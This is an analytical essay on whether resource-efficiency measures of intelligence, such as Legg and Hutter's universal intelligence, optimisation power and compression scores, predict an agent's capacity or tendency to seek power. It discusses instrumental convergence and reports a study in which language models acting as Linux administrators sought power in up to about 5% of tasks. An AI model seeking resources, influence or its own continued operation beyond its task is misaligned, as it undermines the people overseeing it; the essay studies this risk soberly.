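# Do Resource-Efficiency Measures of Intelligence Predict an Agent's Capacity for Power-Seeking?

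## What would it take for an intelligence measure to predict power-seeking?

Power-seeking is behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps the means to influence what happens, such as money, computing hardware, allies or its own continued operation. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry about it because of instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve most final goals, so agents with quite different goals may seek the same things. The worry is usually about highly intelligent agents, but intelligence has no agreed measure. One family of proposals scores an agent by what it achieves relative to the resources it uses, such as the bits it needs to describe its data, the experience it needs to learn a skill, or the computation it performs.

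A high score on a resource-efficiency measure of intelligence might go with a greater capacity to gain power, or with a greater tendency to seek it. Whether it does depends on what we mean by "intelligence", "power" and "predict", and all three words are vague enough to cause confusion.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Formal work on both intelligence and power uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An agent is anything that acts in response to what it observes, and the environment is whatever it acts on. A thermostat, for example, is an agent whose environment is a room. Its policy, or rule for acting, might be "turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above". A reward is a number that scores the state of the environment at each step, and the agent's goal is to make the total reward as large as possible.

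Most theorems about power-seeking assume a simple type of environment, the Markov decision process. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses one with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

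For example, a courier robot might have four states: depot, road, shop and off. At the depot, it can stay, drive onto the road or switch itself off. The road leads to the shop, where the robot can remain. Once off, it cannot leave that state. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step at the depot, 2 for each step at the shop, and 0 in the other states.

Should the robot make the trip? That turns on discounting. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by a factor of γ^t, and the value of a policy is the expected sum of the shrunken rewards:

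V = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

For a robot starting at the depot, staying put is worth 1/(1 − γ) and making the trip is worth 1 + 2γ²/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 these values are 10 and 17.2, so the robot should go. At γ = 0.3 they are about 1.43 and 1.26, so it should stay. The two are equal at γ = 0.5. Like the trip, gaining influence often means giving up reward now for a better position later, so an agent that discounts steeply has little reason to do it, however intelligent it is. The rewards matter just as much. If only the off state gave reward, the best policy would be to switch off at once.

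Some definitions of intelligence use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on a fixed reference machine. For example, a program of a line or so can print a string that repeats "01" half a million times. A record of a million coin tosses, however, almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself, because there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. Changing the reference machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No program can compute K for every string, so a usable score has to approximate it, typically with ordinary data compression, which gives an upper bound.

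K measures a program's length and ignores its running time, so a program with low K can still require an impractical amount of computation. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play to the end would perhaps fit on a page, but it would take billions of years to choose its first move.

### Power held, gained and sought

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The courier robot at the depot has several possible futures, but only one if it is switched off. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power widen the range, ideally in every direction. Turner and colleagues, who quantify a similar idea as POWER, note that money is power because it helps with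 many goals, and that a physically restrained person has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

All of that concerns the power an agent holds, which is the range of outcomes it can bring about from its present position. The capacity to gain power is how far the agent could widen that range if it tried. The tendency to seek power is how likely it is to choose actions that widen it. People conflate these, but it is easy to find cases where an agent is high in one and low in another.

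An heir with no ambition has a great deal of power but doesn't seek any. She has the power to buy a newspaper tomorrow, even though she never will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the similar example of a person who is able to raise her arm while it hangs at her side.

An agent with little power may still have the capacity to gain it. A gifted organiser in a prison cell can bring about very little today, but with a year, a telephone and guards who are easily fooled, she might take control of the prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player miles from any court keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability because she has no ball, racquet or place to play. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin draws a related line between narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's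 internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Intelligence measures are usually meant to capture something narrow, whereas the capacity to gain power is wide. If the organiser were moved to solitary confinement for life, she would lose almost all of that capacity but be as clever as before. A score of the agent alone will therefore miss part of its capacity to gain power unless one compares agents in similar positions.

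Tarsney's definition of power counts every strategy open to the agent from now to the end, so if the prisoner could really escape, that escape is already part of her present power. We can separate the power she has from her capacity to gain more only if we fix a time. We can then compare what she can bring about this week with what she could bring about a year from now if she spent the year trying.

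An agent can have the tendency to seek power without the capacity to gain it, like a candidate who runs for every office and always loses. Capable agents can also have little tendency to seek power. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven leading language models a total of 2,800 tasks as administrators of a Linux computer, and their corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5% per model.

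Much of the philosophical dispute about power-seeking concerns the difference between what would help an agent and what it will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence into two claims. "Goal Realization" says that certain means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" says that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Even Goal Pursuit is well short of what the most pessimistic forecasts require, since most people who pursue money or position don't want to rule the world.

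One can answer that scruples belong to particular goals, and that nobody yet knows which goals a future AI system will have. Tarsney therefore studies agents with randomly generated goals, and finds "an element of truth" in the idea that they will pursue power by default. But this idea predicts less than it seems to, because often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects it to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

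A measure of intelligence might therefore predict an agent's capacity for power-seeking very well without predicting its tendency to seek power at all. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction mathematically. In its model, more of a capability always raises the chance of success at a task, but a propensity such as risk aversion helps only within a certain range, which the paper models as the product of a rising curve and a falling one. An agent that is too reckless or too cautious does badly. If tendencies work this way, there is no reason to expect them to increase with skill.

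### Capability and its cost

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 definitions, some of which emphasize capability and others efficiency. Their own summary, which they also made into a formal score called universal intelligence, describes intelligence as how able an agent is to reach its goals across "a wide range of environments". The summary doesn't mention resources, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability "to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Scarcity is also central to the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition, in which an intelligent system adapts "with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a paper on large language models, avoids the argument over definitions by using the word "capability" instead,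 meaning what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol.

Raw capability is what an agent achieves with the resources it has. A resource-efficiency measure divides that achievement by the resources used, or otherwise adjusts for them. The relevant resources here are description length, experience and compute. Description length is the number of bits in an account of the data, or in the agent's own program, with Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal limit. Experience is the number of examples, trials or games an agent needs to reach a given skill. Compute is the amount of calculation in training or in use, or the energy that calculation consumes. An agent can often trade one resource for another. For example, a learner that replays each game a thousand times before playing the next uses more compute to save experience, so it may score well on experience efficiency but poorly on compute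 efficiency.

Let P(r) be the performance an agent reaches with an amount r of some resource. Its raw capability is P at the amount it actually has. Its efficiency might be the ratio P(r)/r, or the smallest r that reaches a set target. Suppose program A solves 90 problems out of 100 with 1,000 hours of computing, and program B solves 60 with 10 hours. A has the higher raw capability, but B is more efficient by the ratio measure, solving 6 problems an hour to A's 0.09. We can't tell from these figures how B would do with 1,000 hours. It might solve 99 problems, or only 61. A ratio measured at one resource level doesn't determine performance at other levels, and an agent that gains power will have more resources to use.

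It may be better to ask how useful a definition of intelligence is than whether it is right. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines six families of definition, including reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and notes that no existing definition is widely accepted. It judges them by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, including fruitfulness, which means that a good definition should help people state general laws. A reliable link between an intelligence score and power would be such a law, and would count considerably in that score's favour.

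### Three readings of "predict"

The strongest reading is that the score correctly ranks agents' capacity for gaining power, even when their resources differ. This reading would be supported if, among agents with very unequal resources, the more efficient of a pair usually went on to gain more influence. It would fail if large, inefficient agents regularly outdid small, efficient ones, as program A would beat program B in any contest decided by the number of problems solved. A single counterexample would prove little, since the claim is about what usually happens. It matters more that the score is measured before the agents gain influence, because a powerful agent can obtain better training and algorithms, so a high score may be a result of power.

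A more modest claim is that if two agents start with the same money, hardware and position, the more efficient one gains more. This comparison depends on how resources are measured. The political theorist Peter Morriss called reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that this is not a fallacy if one measures resources relationally, because the power of money depends on its distribution. On that view, two agents with a million dollars each have unequal resources if one lives among poor people and the other among billionaires.

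When agents are matched on the resource in the denominator of the score, efficiency and raw capability rank them identically, because dividing every performance by the same r doesn't change their order. A successful prediction would then support raw capability just as much as efficiency. The test can distinguish the two measures only when they can rank the agents differently, for instance when two agents have equal hardware but one learned its skills from far less experience. A steady advantage for the more efficient agent in such matched contests would support this reading. If luck, alliances or desire for power decided the contests instead, and the score were unrelated to who won, that would be evidence against it.

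Efficiency may also add information beyond what raw capability provides. This seems the most interesting reading because there is a plausible reason for it to hold. Suppose two agents perform equally well today, but one uses a tenth of the resources. If more resources become available, the more efficient agent may outperform the other, and getting more resources is a large part of gaining power. This reasoning fails if the more efficient agent's performance levels off early as its resources increase.

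Romero-Alvarado and colleagues ran the kind of test needed here, but on other variables. They trained a classifier to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using ratings of the capabilities the question demands, and then retrained it with ratings for propensities added. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 12 models and six existing benchmarks, the added ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on benchmarks the classifier had not seen (p = 0.0068). When training and test questions came from the same pool of benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Because the study used propensities to predict correct answers, it has no direct bearing on efficiency or power. It does suggest testing any added predictor in unfamiliar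 settings, since it may help only there, and even there the gain may be small.

The same test could use efficiency instead of propensity to predict influence instead of correct answers. If including efficiency improved predictions for new agents in new settings, that would support the third reading. If the improvement disappeared once the test of raw capability was broad enough to include skill at acquiring resources, that would count against the third reading.

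Under any of the three readings, a claim about tendency needs a different outcome measure from a claim about capacity. To measure tendency, we must count how often an agent takes an option that widens its range when it could finish its task without that option. The amount of influence an agent gains doesn't measure tendency, because the heir gained influence without trying to, while the fool tries and gains none.

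## Should intelligence be measured relative to the resources it uses?

The best-known formal score of machine intelligence makes no adjustment for resources. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took their informal summary of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as an equation:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is a rule that gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. Almost anything can be an agent, including a person pushing buttons. The environment, μ, receives the actions and sends back observations and rewards, so the goal is part of the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments (those whose probabilities a program can calculate) in which the total reward never exceeds 1.

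V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. It has no discount rate, because any fixed rate γ gives the agent a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Capping the total reward at 1 keeps V finite without discounting.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) determines how much each environment counts. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. Legg and Hutter's reason is Occam's razor. An agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in from limited observations, and they want agents that favour simple explanations to do better on average. (The weights also depend somewhat on the choice of reference machine.)

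Suppose there were only three environments, with descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. An agent that earns 0.5 in the 3-bit environment, 0.2 in the 5-bit one and nothing in the 10-bit one would score about 0.069, roughly 70 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. A program that was brilliant only at trading shares would also score close to zero, but unlike Deep Blue, it might gain considerable influence.

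The equation doesn't penalize the agent for the resources it uses. K(μ) is the length of the environment's description, not of the agent's program. The agent and the environment take turns, so an agent that takes a century to choose each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves immediately. The equation also leaves out memory, energy and hardware. As Legg and Hutter put it, the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". The highest-scoring agent is AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run.

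Experience is a partial exception, since a slow learner misses out on early rewards. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has earned 90 and the second 36. After 1,000 steps, the totals are 900 and 936. Which agent does better depends on how the environment spreads its rewards over time, but learning faster never hurts. Legg and Hutter say that one could call a fast learner "data efficient".

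### The rat with human abilities

Legg and Hutter considered the mention of scarce resources in some definitions of intelligence, including Kurzweil's and Wang's, "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. If they aren't, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines weren't intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller.

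Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate quantity from intelligence, but they describe finding the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research.

The rat example is persuasive about how people use the word "intelligence". It is less helpful for working out what such rats could do. A rat's brain weighs about 2 grams and a human's about 1,400, so the tissue in one human brain would be enough for 700 of these rats. Each rat is only as capable as one person, but anyone worried about rats taking over would want to know that they come in batches of 700. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, make a similar point about software. Running more copies of an AI system doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, but a large organisation of copies may be much more capable than a single one. (Legg and Hutter are among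 the paper's authors, and it still uses their score, without any charge for resources, to explain what superintelligence would be.)

Wang answered the rat passage in his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*. He grants that every theory idealises, but says a theory that idealises away a defining feature of its subject is no longer very relevant to it, and he takes limited resources to be a defining feature of intelligence. He also argues that systems with limited and unlimited resources have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system need not become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. If he is right, AIXI is a poor guide to real agents, even those with very large computers.

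Wang requires an intelligent system to cope with whatever deadline, goal or information turns up, which is stricter than requiring it to run on a finite computer, as every system does. An ordinary algorithm doesn't meet this requirement. If it needs 3 seconds, it gives the user nothing after 2 seconds and nothing extra after 7. Its resources are finite but sufficient for the problems it accepts, and it doesn't attempt any others. Wang accepts the consequence that once people have an algorithm for a problem and enough hardware to run it, solving that problem takes computation but no intelligence.

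For an agent trying to gain influence, Wang's conditions are more realistic than Legg and Hutter's, because rivals don't wait for the agent to act. But his definition doesn't measure how much an agent gets done. As Chen reads it, adapting means making the fullest use of the available knowledge and resources, with no guarantee of success. A castaway who makes perfect use of a knife and a palm tree would do very well by this standard while having almost no power. A missile's guidance computer has all the knowledge and resources its task requires, so in Wang's terms it merely computes, even though the missile can destroy its target.

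### Bits of optimisation and what they cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of achievement that can be divided by resources. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with all the possible outcomes, ranked by the agent's own preferences, and asks how many are at least as good as the one the agent got:

optimisation power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

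Suppose a safe has 1,024 combinations and only one opens it. A burglar who opens the safe has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. If four combinations work, the figure is 8 bits. Each additional bit means the agent has hit a target half the size. Nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and Yudkowsky offers it as an ideal to approximate.

The measure depends on how rare an outcome is, which can differ from how hard it is to reach. In the comments on Yudkowsky's follow-up, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), a reader named Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of 10 million bits. The first is to output all 0s or all 1s. Only two strings do this, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output a file that plays as a nice-sounding song. Many more strings do this, so success counts for fewer bits, although writing a program to compose songs is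 much harder. Yudkowsky replied that a string of identical bits seems easy because we can immediately think of a short program for it. If a searcher could only submit random strings to a black box that tested them, a string of identical bits would be harder to find than a song.

If intelligence is the ability to achieve unlikely goals, it is hard to tell apart from wealth and power, which also let people achieve them, as when a burglar bribes a locksmith. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem when he asked "what distinguishes this from wealth and power". Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation across many domains, and he roughly measured efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The division is therefore partly a way to separate intelligence from wealth and power. That may improve the concept of intelligence, but it is a poor starting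 point for predicting what an agent can bring about, because it removes much of what makes agents powerful.

Suppose agent A achieves 30 bits of optimisation with 3 units of resource, and agent B achieves 60 bits with 60 units. A gets 10 bits per unit and B gets 1, so A is ten times as efficient. But chance would match A's outcome about once in a billion tries, and B's about once in a billion billion. If the two agents want incompatible things and their positions are otherwise the same, B looks more worrying.

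The ratio doesn't show whether A would overtake B if A also had 60 units. If A's bits grew in proportion to its resources, it would reach 600 bits. If each doubling of resources added only one bit, it would reach about 34, still far behind B. Both growth patterns are consistent with A's 30 bits at 3 units.

Blind search gains about one bit per doubling of the number of tries. A program that tries outcomes at random and keeps the best will, after n tries, typically have found something in about the top 1/n, which is worth log₂ n bits. With 1,024 tries it gets about 10 bits, or 0.01 bits per try. With about a million tries it gets 20 bits, or 0.00002 per try. By this ratio, the same program is about 500 times less efficient with the larger budget. Whenever returns diminish, an efficiency score depends partly on the budget at which it is measured, and agents with small budgets look better.

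Yudkowsky conceded most of this when Hanson objected that dividing by resources made little sense. He called the division "very naive" and "handwaving". In his own example, one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thinks the second mind is probably better designed. This is because a blind search would need about a trillion times as many tries to get 80 bits as to get 40, while the second mind needed only twice as many operations as the first.

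Hanson wanted to use a production function instead, which economists use to describe a system's output for each combination of inputs. It would show how much output rises when a particular input increases. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by resources, only at the margin, and that many inputs and outputs have no common unit. For example, it is unclear how much of a resource a writer uses when she draws on a thousand unique memories to produce a unique essay. Market prices would provide a common unit, but only because other people have already judged what things are worth. A mind that would trade one unit of memory for two of processing power might have a good balance of the two, or it might just be bad at using processors.

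He didn't want to drop resources from the measure, because evolution would then look as intelligent as human engineers. Given 3.85 billion years and as many experiments as evolution has had, he argued, engineers would produce far better designs. This argument compares performance at equal resources, and he admitted that he might have to settle for such comparisons. They give a partial ordering, in which some pairs of agents have no ranking. A and B can't be ranked until somebody tests them on the same budget.

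### Building resources into the definition

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, kept the ratio and made it precise. His efficient pragmatic general intelligence starts from Legg and Hutter's sum but replaces their weights with ones that reflect the environments and goals an agent is likely to meet. Leaving out the time limits on goals, it is:

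Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) γ(g, μ) η(Q) V(π, μ, g) / Q

Here ν(μ) is the weight of environment μ, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of goal g in that environment (it isn't a discount rate). V measures how well the agent achieves the goal. Q is an amount of computing resources, and η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses that amount. The sum runs over environments, goals and values of Q, and an achievement counts for less if it took more computation.

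Dividing by Q can rank an agent that acts at random above a capable one. Legg and Hutter point out that some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, so even a random agent gets some reward. Suppose it averages 0.1 and uses 1 unit of computation, while a capable agent averages 0.9 and uses 1,000. Their scores are 0.1 and 0.0009, so by this measure the random agent is over a hundred times as intelligent. Choosing weights that exclude easy environments would help, but a slightly skilled agent that uses little computation would still have a large advantage. Goertzel also defines a score without the division, called pragmatic general intelligence, which seems better for predicting what an agent can bring about.

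Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided using a ratio of performance to resources by holding the machine constant. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), a program is bounded optimal if no other program running on the same machine would do better in the environments it faces. If a chess computer has one second per move, a program that finds a decent move in that time beats one that would need an hour to find the perfect move. They also define a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if some fixed speed-up of the machine would let it do at least as well as any program on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. In *Space Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring contrast bounded optimality with the Legg–Hutter definition, in which intelligence does not depend on how much computation the agent needs.

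Russell and Subramanian proposed that AI could usefully be treated as the study of bounded optimality. Bounded optimality is an attractive goal for an engineer, but it is little help in comparing agents on different machines. The best possible program for a pocket calculator is bounded optimal, yet a poorly written program in a data centre will outdo it at nearly everything. When two programs run on the same machine, the better one is both more efficient and more capable, so Legg and Hutter would have no reason to object to ranking it higher.

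Time is the easiest resource to include in a practical test. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed an "anytime" test, also based on Kolmogorov complexity. An examiner can stop it at any moment and still get an estimate of the agent's intelligence, and longer tests give better estimates. Each exercise lasts for a set time, so a slow agent gets fewer chances to act and learn. This fixes a problem in Legg and Hutter's scheme, which lets an agent take a century over each move. But an agent can still gain speed by using more hardware, and the test doesn't account for that.

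Penalizing energy use would cover some of that. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces Legg and Hutter's infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, and scores an algorithm together with the hardware that runs it. This makes physical sense, but the score is an unstable predictor, because the same software could become more efficient by moving to a better chip, without learning anything. *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) makes the choice of resource a parameter of the score.

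### A curve instead of a ratio

If efficiency varies with the budget, one can report performance at every budget. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, does this using what he calls grasp, the set of performance levels a system can reach with a given amount of work. As the budget grows, these sets trace out a curve. One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every level the other can, using no more work than the other needs. This is close to the partial ordering that Yudkowsky was willing to accept, but with explicit budgets. When two curves cross, neither system dominates. For example, one chess engine may play better with little computation while another gains more from a large budget, and a single efficiency figure would not show this difference.

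The comparison is fair only if both systems get the same help. Sunehag gives the example of a program that searches for a secret string of n bits by testing every candidate. If someone reveals λ of the bits, the program needs at most 2^(n−λ) tests. For a 20-bit string, that is about a million tests without help and 1,024 with half the bits revealed. Sunehag therefore fixes the length of any hint before comparing work.

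What an agent already has in store matters in the same way. A chess engine with a table of solved endgames does little work during a game because somebody did the work earlier. Sunehag counts the table as part of the engine's state and treats the cost of building it as a separate question. (He puts François Chollet's well-known measure on that side too, because it concerns the cost of acquiring a skill.)

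A system with low grasp can still succeed by doing a large amount of work, which Sunehag calls grind. His example is a mathematical result from September 2026. OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and had produced about 130 billion tokens of output. They had proved that a version of the equations with a smooth external force can break down in finite time. The theorem is proved regardless of how many tokens it took. Likewise, an agent with enough resources can gain influence by grinding, and its inefficiency does not reduce the influence it gains.

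Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more compute fails in virtually all domains beyond toy problems, including chess, and that breakthroughs have come from searching more efficiently. In theory, an agent's universal intelligence can keep rising with compute if it has the right algorithms, but brute-force versions of those algorithms need very rapidly growing compute to make steady gains. Efficiency is therefore often why an agent has high raw capability, even though dividing by resources is a poor way to measure either one. It is more useful to know how the agent's capability grows with compute and how much compute it can use.

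*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a way of scoring performance and explicit resource budgets. If we apply this to power, "A is more capable than B" is an incomplete claim until we specify the budget. A forecast also needs the budget that the agent will have when it acts, which may be much larger than the one in the test.

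### Would a billion dollars make someone more intelligent?

Legg and Hutter's wording, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", seems to count an agent's resources as part of its intelligence. In the forum post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, MichaelA points out that a billion dollars would vastly increase his ability to do this without affecting anything we would usually call his intelligence. The same goes for strength, charisma and influential friends. If the definition covers all of these, intelligence predicts power trivially, because it already includes most of the things that make people powerful.

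A commenter replied that money belongs to the state of the world. Universal intelligence scores an agent across all computable environments, and the agent can't carry a bank balance from one to the next, only its ability to reason. On this view, MichaelA confused achieving goals in one fixed environment, which depends on power and resources, with earning high reward across many environments.

MichaelA wasn't fully convinced, arguing that a billion dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any country, at any time from 1900 to 2020, which is surely a "wide range". Knowing when each US president was born and died would help far less often, yet we usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence. MichaelA added that charisma and physical strength seem to belong to a person as much as intelligence does. The commenter answered that the formal score applies to learning algorithms. An algorithm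 might come with social skills, or learn them easily, but it can't be physically stronger than another algorithm. MichaelA accepted that the definition works under these assumptions but complained that the informal version leaves them out.

He suggested that intelligence helps an agent choose its plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. If so, intelligence could affect an agent's tendency to seek power as well as its capacity to gain it. A billion dollars makes it easier for an agent to do what it was already trying to do, but greater intelligence might lead the agent to choose a different plan, which could involve more or less power-seeking.

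The commenter's reply works for money, at least in the formal version, but not for computing hardware. Legg and Hutter treat the agent's calculations as part of π and don't penalize them. A chess program that looks twenty moves ahead is a different π from the same program looking five moves ahead, and usually a better one. Spending the billion dollars on chips for an AI system could therefore raise its universal intelligence. Keeping the money in the system's bank account would not change its score, even though the money could still buy the chips later.

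## Does better compression make an agent more able to steer events?

Data compression measures efficiency in bits. Given the same data, the better of two compressors can store it in a smaller file. The connection to influence isn't obvious, since zip programs compress data without influencing events. The argument for a connection is that an agent that compresses well can also predict well, and an agent that predicts well can pick the actions that lead to the outcomes it wants. The first step holds because compression and prediction are equivalent. The second step is weaker because prediction and control aren't equivalent, although some theorems connect them.

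### Why prediction and compression are the same task

A good code uses few bits for likely events and more for unlikely ones. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event and it happens, the ideal code based on that forecast uses −log₂ p bits to record it. An event with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, and one with probability 1 takes 0 bits.

Suppose a weather station records ten days, nine dry and one wet. A forecaster who gives even odds every day needs 10 bits to encode the record. One who gives a 90% chance of dry weather each day needs 0.15 bits for each dry day and 3.32 for the wet one, or about 4.7 in total. One who says 99% needs fewer bits for the dry days but 6.64 for the wet one, or about 6.8 in total, because the forecast was overconfident. The forecaster whose probabilities best fit what happened gets the shortest code.

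Arithmetic coding uses such forecasts to produce an actual file. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the probabilities. It keeps the part that matches the first day's weather, divides that part again for the second day, and so on. With a 75% chance of dry weather each day, the sequence dry, dry, wet leads to the interval from 0.421875 to 0.5625. Its width is 9/64, the probability of the whole sequence. The binary digits 1000 are enough to identify this interval, and a decoder with the same forecasts can repeat the divisions to recover the weather. The code takes 4 bits, compared with an ideal length of 2.8. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains that, with exact arithmetic, the overhead stays below two bits however long the message is.

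Compressed lengths can also be converted back into probabilities. If adding "u" to a text makes the compressed file 1 bit longer and adding "x" makes it 6 bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns "u" 32 times the probability of "x". Developers train language models to minimise the sum of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model assigns to each next piece of text, so they are training compressors even if nobody uses the models to compress files.

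### The Hutter Prize

Marcus Hutter, who devised universal intelligence with Shane Legg, has paid people to compress Wikipedia since 2006. Contestants now work on enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English edition, and must reproduce it exactly. An entry's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it:

total length = L(M) − log₂ P(X | M)

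Here X is the text, M is the contestant's model of it, and L(M) is the length of the model in bits. A model that memorised Wikipedia would give the text probability 1, so the second term would be zero, but the model would be about as long as a compressed copy of the text. The total is a practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* page, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll reduced the total to 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, about a ninth of the original size.

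Hutter illustrates the link between compression and prediction with a string of 1,000 digits in *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page. Someone who recognises them as digits of π can compress them and predict the next one, but someone who sees only random digits can do neither. Similarly, a reader needs grammar, some idea of counting, and knowledge of the subject to guess the missing words in an encyclopedia article. Mahoney (2006) even argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* that ideal text compression would be equivalent to passing the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation.

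Hutter calls good prediction "key for being able to act well", and uses sequential decision theory to specify how an agent should use its model. So even on his account, compression provides only the model, and the agent still needs a way to plan.

### What happens when we count the model

Delétang and colleagues tested how well language models compress. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech, cut into pieces of 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), shrank the text to 8.3% of its size, while the common program gzip managed 32.3% even without the cutting. Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, but it also shrank the images to 48.0% and the speech to 21.0%. PNG and FLAC, formats designed for images and sound, reached 58.5% and 30.3% at best. (These figures are from the paper's results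 table. The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4% for Chinchilla.)

A much smaller model trained only on Wikipedia compressed the text to 17.0% of its original size but made the images and speech more than twice as large. A model can therefore compress familiar data well but predict other kinds of data terribly. This matters for power because an agent that gains influence is likely to face situations it hasn't seen before.

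These figures all leave out the size of the model. When the researchers added it, at two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla's total came to 140 times the size of the original text, while gzip's barely changed. Under the Hutter Prize's way of scoring description length, gzip is over 400 times better than Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla can draft a letter to a bank and gzip can't, so in this comparison the resource-adjusted score is a very bad guide to what each program could bring about.

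Whether a larger model compresses better once its own size is counted depends on how much data there is. Chinchilla saves an extra 24% of the text, so its savings would offset its 140 gigabytes after roughly 580 gigabytes of similar text. In a more extreme example from *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a model that is a terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte offsets its extra size only after about 800 terabytes. The essay concludes that counting model size is an elegant way to prevent cheating but also excludes the large models that have driven recent progress in AI.

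Contestants can partly avoid the size penalty for trained parameters by submitting an untrained network that learns as it goes through the file. The network predicts each piece of text before training on it, and the decompressor repeats the same training, so the submission doesn't need to include the trained parameters. This makes the submission smaller but takes more compute. According to the Hutter Prize page, large networks have achieved the best compression this way but are too slow to qualify.

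### Do better compressors solve more problems?

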